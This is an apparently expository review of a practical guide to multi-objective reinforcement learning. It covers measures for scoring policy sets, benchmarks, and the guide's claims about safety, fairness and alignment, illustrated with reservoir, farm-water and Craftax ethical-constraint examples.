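Scoring a set of policies is harder than scoring a single one. Hayes and colleagues distinguish *axiomatic* measures, which treat the Pareto front or the convex hull as the ideal, from *utility-based* measures, which estimate what users would get from the set, and they prefer the latter. The table applies six measures to {A, C} and {A, B, C}.

| Measure | {A, C} | {A, B, C} | Better when |
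|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume, measured from (−1, −1) | 21 | 37 | Higher |
| Sparsity | 200 | 52 | Lower |
| Additive epsilon | 4 | 0 | Lower |
| Coverage ratio, compared with the Pareto front | 0.8 | 1 | Higher |
| Expected utility, for linear users with uniform weights | 7.5 | 7.5 | Higher |
| Maximal utility loss, for a user who values the smaller entry | 4 | 0 | Lower |

*Hypervolume* is the area (or volume, with more than two objectives) of the region of outcomes that the set dominates, measured from a reference point. With the reference point at (−1, −1), A and C each cover a rectangle of area 11 and overlap by 1, so together they cover 21. B adds a square of area 16.

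Hypervolume is widely used, but Hayes and colleagues recommend other measures because an area means nothing to a user. An extreme policy that nobody wants can raise the hypervolume a lot, while a valuable policy close to others may add very little. Policies such as B also increase it even when all users have linear utility functions and none would choose them. Percentage increases are unreliable too, because they depend on the reference point. B adds 16 whether we measure from (−1, −1) or (−10, −10), but this is a 76% increase from the first point and 5% from the second.

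*Sparsity* measures the gaps between neighbouring policies. With $\tilde S_j$ for the sorted values of objective $j$,

$$Sp(S) = \frac{1}{|S|-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|-1}\left(\tilde S_j(i) - \tilde S_j(i+1)\right)^2$$

Low sparsity gives the user a finer choice, but a tight cluster of bad policies also has a sparsity close to zero. In the preprint, Hayes and colleagues treated lower values as better. In the published version, they paired sparsity with hypervolume and warned readers to put the objectives on similar scales first.

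The *additive epsilon* measure is the smallest $\varepsilon$ such that, for every policy on the Pareto front, the set contains one that is at most $\varepsilon$ worse on each objective:

$$I_{\varepsilon+} = \inf\{\varepsilon : \forall V^{\pi} \in PF\ \exists V^{\pi'} \in S\ \forall i:\ V_i^{\pi} \le V_i^{\pi'} + \varepsilon\}$$

Without B it is 4, because A falls 4 short of B on the second objective. Hayes and colleagues consider it more useful than hypervolume because we can use it to learn something about a given user's utility. A user who cares only about the smaller entry cannot lose more than $\varepsilon$. For other users the limit depends on how steeply their utility changes. Someone who multiplies the two entries, like the patient who multiplies efficacy by comfort, would lose 16 without B.

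The *coverage ratio* compares the policies an algorithm finds with a known true coverage set. Precision $p$ is the share of the found policies that match one in the true set, recall $r$ is the share of the true set that the algorithm found, and the ratio is $2pr/(p+r)$. A policy counts as a match if its value is within a chosen relative distance of the true policy's value.

Hayes and colleagues raise several objections to this measure. It penalises extra policies as heavily as missing ones. For linear users, whose true set is {A, C}, adding B lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.8 although it harms nobody. The measure also does not account for how much utility each policy brings, and the matching distance is arbitrary. It can also count one true policy twice. With a matching distance of 5%, a set containing A and a near-copy worth (9.9, 0) gets a perfect score against {A, C}, even though C is missing.

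The *expected utility metric* averages over a distribution $P_u$ of users, each of whom picks their favourite policy:

$$EUM = E_{P_u}\left[\max_{\pi \in S} u(V^{\pi})\right]$$

The *maximal utility loss* looks at the user who loses most by choosing from $S$ instead of the full optimal set $S^*$:

$$MUL = \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}}\left(\max_{\pi^* \in S^*} u(V^{\pi^*}) - \max_{\pi \in S} u(V^{\pi})\right)$$

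Hayes and colleagues recommend these two measures when nobody can measure users' utility directly. They caution that computing expected utility requires a good guess about who the users are. Adding B doesn't change expected utility if all users have linear utility functions, but would raise it from 3.75 to 5.75 if half of them valued the smaller entry. Computing maximal utility loss requires the true optimal set or a good substitute, such as all the policies found by the algorithms being compared.

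For a user whose utility is the smaller entry and who gets one fixed policy, the loss without B is 4, the same as the epsilon measure. But utility has no natural unit. Multiplying this user's utility function by 10 raises the loss to 40 without changing any of their choices, so researchers have to agree on a scale before they compare users.

Hayes and colleagues use the training of MONES to show that the measures can diverge. They report that at iteration 7, expected utility almost doubled while hypervolume rose by 30%. They infer that hypervolume goes up when the set improves but doesn't reflect the user's utility. B supports that conclusion better than these percentages do. The returns are negative, so doubling the expected utility would make it worse. They presumably mean that it rose about halfway to zero, for instance from −40 to −20. Adding 100 to every score would turn that into an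 increase from 60 to 80, or 33%, without changing any user's choice. The 30% likewise depends on the reference point, which was the worst return found during training.

The expected utility in this experiment also assumed that users have linear utility functions with uniformly distributed weights. But the reason for computing a Pareto front was that the operator's utility might not be linear, and under the linear assumption, including a policy like B does not raise the expected utility.

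### Checking the values before the user chooses

A user can choose well only if the value vectors are accurate. In planning they are often exact, but in reinforcement learning they are estimates, which can be noisy or biased, and neural networks add further errors. A user might reject the best policy because its estimate is too low, or choose one that turns out worse than its estimate. Hayes and colleagues therefore advise designers to extract the policies and evaluate them thoroughly in separate runs before anyone selects one, rather than show users the algorithm's own estimates.

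This is good advice, partly because choosing the policies with the best estimates favours lucky ones. If 50 policies were equally good and their estimates had independent, normally distributed errors, the best-looking policy would on average seem about 2.2 standard errors better than it is. MONES measures returns directly instead of learning a value function, but an average of 10 runs can still be noisy, so some of the 11 non-dominated policies may have been lucky. Running each policy 1,000 times would cut the standard error to a tenth. For an ESR user, the evaluation should also record the result of every run.

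### Benchmarks since the guide

Hayes and colleagues also complain that researchers have few good test problems. They list 20 benchmarks, but seven involve simulated robots and four are versions of Deep Sea Treasure, in which an agent steers a submarine, trading off the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. They ask for problems with more objectives, longer time horizons and incomplete information.

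Felten and colleagues responded with two software libraries. MO-Gymnasium provides more than 20 environments with a common interface. It is based on the standard Gymnasium library but returns a list of rewards at each step. MORL-Baselines contained 11 algorithms at publication. Only three of them handle non-linear utility functions, and two of those are for deterministic environments.

MORL-Baselines includes both of the guide's preferred measures but defines them only for users with linear utility functions. It also includes hypervolume, sparsity and the *inverted generational distance*, which is based on how far each policy on a reference front is from the nearest policy in the set being judged. Felten and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on which measures to use. The choice can change how algorithms rank. On a simulated running robot, two related algorithms did better on hypervolume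 and expected utility, while two others did better on sparsity.

Researchers still use hypervolume despite the guide's advice, now often alongside a utility measure. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) reports the best average hypervolume rank across eight MO-Gymnasium tasks, along with strong expected utility. Ranks avoid the problem of scale but don't show how large the differences are. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) reports both utility and hypervolume, and assumes throughout that users have linear utility functions.

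Chen and colleagues defend linear weights by citing a proof that such weights can reach any point on the Pareto front, which holds when policies may randomise. Kubo and colleagues object that in practice linear methods tend towards the extremes. The coin toss between A and C, worth (5, 5), shows why. It is optimal only when the weights are equal, and then A and C score just as well, so no choice of weights will reliably lead a linear learner to it.

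More realistic dam simulations are now available. In *MORL4Water*, Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) built environments for the Nile, with four objectives and monthly decisions over 20 years, and for the Susquehanna in the eastern United States, with six objectives and a decision every four hours for a year. Most of the general-purpose algorithms they tested did worse than a specialised evolutionary method from water management, especially on the higher-dimensional problems.

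## The guide's claims about safety and ethics, and its use since 2022

Floods harm people, so even the simple reservoir task involves a safety objective. More generally, Hayes and colleagues call multi-objective agents "a suitable mechanism for developing human-aligned artificial intelligence", meaning AI whose behaviour fits people's own aims and doesn't harm them. They expect such agents to handle safety constraints, ethics and legal restrictions. They don't claim that separate objectives are necessary or sufficient for alignment.

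### Risk, explanation and fairness

A risk-aware agent has to weigh its expected reward against some measure of risk. Hayes and colleagues mention the variance of the reward, the worst outcome and the probability of reaching a known error state. They see a strong parallel with multi-objective decisions, because the agent combines reward and risk through some utility function.

The parallel is closest for error states. If the agent receives −1 the first time it enters such a state, and there is no discounting, the value of that objective is minus the probability of entering it. Suppose one dam policy is worth (10, −0.02) for energy and floods, and another (8, −0.001). The operator can see both flood risks and decide whether two extra units of energy justify another 1.9 percentage points of risk. The parallel is weaker for variance and worst outcomes, because neither is an average of rewards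 added up over a run. To handle them, the agent has to learn more about the distribution of results than its average.

The argument about explanation is the same as in the vase example. Hayes and colleagues add that explanations build trust and help people check for bias. The argument they cite for this is about splitting a single reward into its terms, so it too supports recording objectives separately more than optimising them separately.

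For fairness, each objective can be the result for one person. Hayes and colleagues expect that stakeholders would often reject a policy that is best for most people but much worse for a few. One remedy is to maximise the result of whoever does worst. Another is *Lorenz dominance*, a refinement of Pareto dominance that favours balanced results. We sort the values from lowest to highest and add them up cumulatively to get the Lorenz vector:

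$$L(V) = \left(v_{(1)},\; v_{(1)}+v_{(2)},\; \ldots,\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{(i)}\right)$$

A policy Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector Pareto-dominates the other's. With two people, the first entry is what the worse-off person gets and the second is the total. In this example, which is not from the guide, four policies divide water between two farms:

| Policy | Farm 1 | Farm 2 | Lorenz vector | Product |
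|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 8 | 2 | (2, 10) | 16 |
| F | 4 | 7 | (4, 11) | 28 |
| G | 5 | 5 | (5, 10) | 25 |
| H | 20 | 1 | (1, 21) | 20 |

No policy here Pareto-dominates another. But F Lorenz-dominates E, because the worse-off farm gets 4 instead of 2 and the total is 11 instead of 10. G also Lorenz-dominates E. Removing E leaves F, G and H, and Hayes and colleagues suggest using such a set as the starting point for a negotiation.

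Lorenz dominance is a weak test of fairness. H passes although farm 2 gets almost nothing, because no other policy has such a high total. The test also assumes that we can compare the two farms' benefits. If we measured farm 2's results in units a quarter of the size, E would be worth (8, 8). It would then be the most equal of the four policies, and none of the others would dominate it.

Hayes and colleagues accept treating each person's interests as a separate objective. They object when researchers give each objective its own agent, then let the agents vote or look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. Neither method guarantees a good policy for the user. Suppose two policies score (6, 6, 0) and (5, 5, 10) for energy, irrigation and flood safety. The first wins the vote by two to one, but a user who weights the objectives equally values it at 12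 and the second at 20. A Nash equilibrium can also be Pareto-dominated, meaning that another policy is better on at least one objective and no worse on the others.

The guide's introduction also contains a moral argument. With a single reward, a designer has to combine ethical factors with others, such as economic outcomes, and Hayes and colleagues think many people may find this unacceptable. They repeat the point in the three-page summary, where they cite Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2008), but they offer no data on what people accept.

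It isn't clear that separate objectives remove what people object to, either. A council that chooses the dam policy worth (8, −0.001) over the one worth (10, −0.02) has still decided that two units of energy aren't worth the extra flood risk. But the council makes that decision itself after seeing the options, instead of an engineer making it in advance. That may satisfy many critics, but not those who think nobody should make the trade-off.

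### What the claims rest on

Hayes and colleagues support their claims about safety and ethics with arguments and citations. The reservoir experiment, the only one in the guide, compares two algorithms but doesn't test whether either is safer, fairer or easier to explain than an agent with a single reward.

For the alignment claim, Hayes and colleagues rely chiefly on *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018), by Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues. Vamplew and Dazeley later worked on the guide too. In the 2018 paper, Vamplew and colleagues observe that ethical, legal and safety-based proposals for constraining AI all involve several factors that may conflict, and they show that utility functions can represent these proposals. A designer can therefore express ethical limits as utility functions, but utility functions can also represent almost any other consistent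 ranking of outcomes, including harmful ones. The result also doesn't establish whether a trained agent will respect the limits.

Two years after the guide, Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon reviewed the field from an ethical perspective in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* and found the subject underexplored. They looked for four properties: learning what the user wants, adapting when values change, following norms and taking other agents into account. Of the 13 methods they classified, four had two of these properties and the other nine had one.

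### Missing objectives and disputed ones

Separate objectives can't help with something that nobody thought to include. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) traces misalignment to mis-specified objectives and to differences in information between an AI system and the people it acts for. A designer can mis-specify a list of rewards as easily as a single reward.

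Hayes and colleagues could reply that the review-and-adjust scenario is meant for this. In their traffic example, the designers split the pollution objective in two after seeing the problem around the school on the map. But the remedy depends on someone looking in the right place. It also works much better in a simulator, because the damage an agent does in the real world may be irreversible.

Even when someone finds the gap, adding an objective is an open research problem, as Hayes and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest keeping an archive of the agent's experience so that it can learn about a new objective without acting in the world again. In 2024, Deschamps and colleagues said they knew of no work on reward lists that can grow. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, still assume that the number of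 objectives is known, and cite the guide and the 2013 survey for this convention.

According to Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, most algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, and most studies consider two to four. They point out that representing Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values would require ten. One of the guide's own examples, on military purchasing, mentions 17 objectives for buying a tank.

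Someone also has to choose the utility function. In the example of the two farms, a planner who maximises total water picks H, one who maximises the product picks F, and one who looks after the worse-off farm picks G. Choosing a well-known fairness function doesn't settle it. The *generalised Gini* function, which several researchers have used to train fair agents, sorts the results and gives the lowest ones the most weight:

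$$GGF_w(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\, v_i^{\uparrow}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \ldots > w_d$$

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, G scores higher than H, by 5 to 2.9, but with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, H scores higher, by 6.7 to 5. All of these rules leave out anyone who isn't on the list, such as people who fish in the lake.

Hayes and colleagues would leave the choice to the stakeholders, for instance by having a local council or government pick from the computed policies. This keeps engineers from deciding alone, but it doesn't settle whose interests count or how much. In 2024, Vamplew and colleagues, who include Hayes and Dazeley, argued that it is very hard to write one utility function for everybody in advance, and warned that such a function may reflect average preferences and neglect minorities. Consulting people or holding a vote on the finished policies takes time, and all voting systems have known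 weaknesses.

Their paper also links the guide to the training of language models. Some developers already use separate reward models for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and one team trades off 19 objectives. Another method, "rewarded soups", fine-tunes one copy of a model for each objective and averages the copies' parameters, weighted to match the trade-off a user wants, so users can change the trade-off without retraining. But several of these systems use weighted sums or averages, and Hayes and colleagues worry most about ethical preferences that a weighted sum can't express. Vamplew and colleagues knew of no agent that handled both several values and several people who rank those values differently.

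### Limits instead of trade-offs

Some safety requirements are limits that a designer may not want the agent to trade off at all. Deschamps and colleagues note that a self-driving car should follow local traffic rules, both for safety and so that human drivers can predict what it will do. They consider guarantees crucial in such cases. One way to provide them is *shielding*, which uses formal logic to enforce chosen properties on an agent's behaviour. In their review, they described extending shielding to several objectives as future work.

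Hayes and colleagues could answer that a limit can be expressed as a utility function that drops sharply when the limit is breached. Under SER, the limit applies to the average over many runs, and under ESR it applies to each run. This is true, but a utility function only penalises breaches. The agent may still commit them while it is learning, and occasionally afterwards by chance, whereas a shield blocks the forbidden action.

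Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested some of these options. They used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, fights and builds tools. They added three ethical rules, each of which forbids something that can earn points:

- *No Killing*: the agent must not kill harmless creatures such as cows.
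- *Sustainability*: it must not harvest more than eight units of wood per episode.
- *Proportional Force*: it must not kill hostile creatures from more than five tiles away.

They compared four training methods. The first adds a penalty of 10 points per violation to the game reward, and in some versions also ends the episode. The second uses a weighted sum of game reward and ethics, with five different weights. The third is a *Lagrangian* method, which raises the penalty whenever the average number of violations exceeds a budget and lowers it when the average falls below. The fourth applies a non-linear utility function to each episode, as ESR requires. With $R$ for the game score, $v$ for the number of violations, $k$ for the number allowed and $\sigma$ for a function that switches smoothly from 0 to 1, it is

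$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - \rho_u v$$

Suppose the agent has 30 points and is allowed one kill, with $\rho_u = 1$. The first kill lowers its utility from 30 to about 29. The second lowers it from about 29 to about −2, because the agent no longer gets credit for any of its points.

The study took 183 training runs, each a billion steps long, with three random seeds per setting. Without any ethical training, the agent scored 37 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of No Killing episodes. Reducing violations to almost nothing cost every method about 16% of that score. On average score and average violations, the four methods were indistinguishable. The differences appeared when Singh and colleagues counted violations in each of about 2,400 episodes per agent:

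| Agent on No Killing | Average score | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode utility, one kill allowed | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average of 0.5 kills allowed | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, weight of 0.1 on ethics | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The last comparison seems to disadvantage the weighted sum, although Singh and colleagues describe it as generous to that method because its agent had a higher score. That agent earned its extra point by killing more, with about 1.8 times as many violations per step as the per-episode agent, so we would expect its worst episodes to be worse. The Lagrangian agent is a better comparison, and the per-episode agent's advantage over it is real but small in absolute terms. The advantage was larger on Sustainability, where the per-episode agent went more than one unit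 over the wood limit in 10% of episodes and the Lagrangian agent in 55%, though one training run collapsed on that task.

The per-episode agent killed something in about half of its episodes (48% in one of the paper's tables, 56% in another) because its utility function allowed one kill. The strict version, which allowed none, almost never killed but scored only 30.9.

These results support the guide's advice to decide between SER and ESR early. If a good episode can't make up for harm done in a bad one, an agent that does well on average may still be unacceptable. The results give less support to the broader claim about alignment, because the weighted sum also kept ethics as a separate objective and had the worst tail of the three methods. The per-episode method turns its utility function into a single reward by giving the agent the change in utility after each step, $u(R_t) - u(R_{t-1})$,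 where $R_t$ is now the running total of both objectives. Without discounting, these changes add up to the utility of the whole episode, so a standard algorithm can maximise it as long as the agent sees the running totals. The benefit therefore comes from a non-linear utility function and a memory of past rewards, which a designer can combine with a scalar reward.

The test doesn't show whether hard constraints are better, because the Lagrangian method limits only the average, and Singh and colleagues didn't try a shield or a strict cap. They plan to test a cap later.

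Proportional Force shows the trouble that poorly measured objectives cause. The rule considers only distance, so shooting a distant archer who is attacking counts as a violation. Even the agent trained only on the game reward rarely broke the rule, so ethical training had almost nothing to correct. Singh and colleagues fitted a utility function to examples from this task, none of which had more than one violation. The function ranked some episodes with three violations above episodes with one, and the agent trained on it lost about 1.5 points and was no safer.

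Other evidence is more limited. Deschamps and colleagues report strong results for agents that pursue a task while disturbing their surroundings as little as possible, but only in environments with discrete states and actions.

### How researchers use the guide

Recent papers that cite the guide mostly take definitions from it. Singh and colleagues cite it for the distinction between SER and ESR, which their whole experiment depends on. Mertens and colleagues, who include three of the guide's authors, start from the same two criteria, then argue that problems such as toxic exposure need more than one timescale.

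Drago and colleagues use the guide mainly as a reference for the field. They study learning from an expert who compares two runs and may call them incomparable because each is better on a different objective. Most preference-learning methods discard such answers, but Drago and colleagues treat them as evidence that the objectives conflict. They prove that, with two or more objectives, any model meeting their basic requirements makes the fitting problem non-convex, so an algorithm may get stuck at a poor solution. Their work is relevant to the guide's fifth step, in which software may learn a user's preferences from comparisons.

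The taxonomy has also become popular. Deschamps and colleagues describe the version in the 2013 survey and the guide as the most commonly used, and organise their own review around it. In 2024, Vamplew and colleagues used the guide's decision-support scenario and referred readers to the guide for a fuller account of the methods. The guide's five-step procedure, its most practical contribution, appears much less in these papers than its vocabulary does.

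In 2023 the authors presented the guide at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, as a three-page summary. The summary omits the claim that multi-objective agents are a suitable mechanism for alignment.

The guide is a standard reference for the field, but not the only one. Singh, Drago, Deschamps and their colleagues all cite it alongside the 2013 survey, often for the same definition, and Hayes and colleagues recommend the survey for the theory. The guide is the better starting point for someone with a problem to solve, because it covers more scenarios, newer algorithms and ways of evaluating them. The review by Deschamps and colleagues is newer and shorter, but it concentrates on ethics and refers readers to the two older works for the details.
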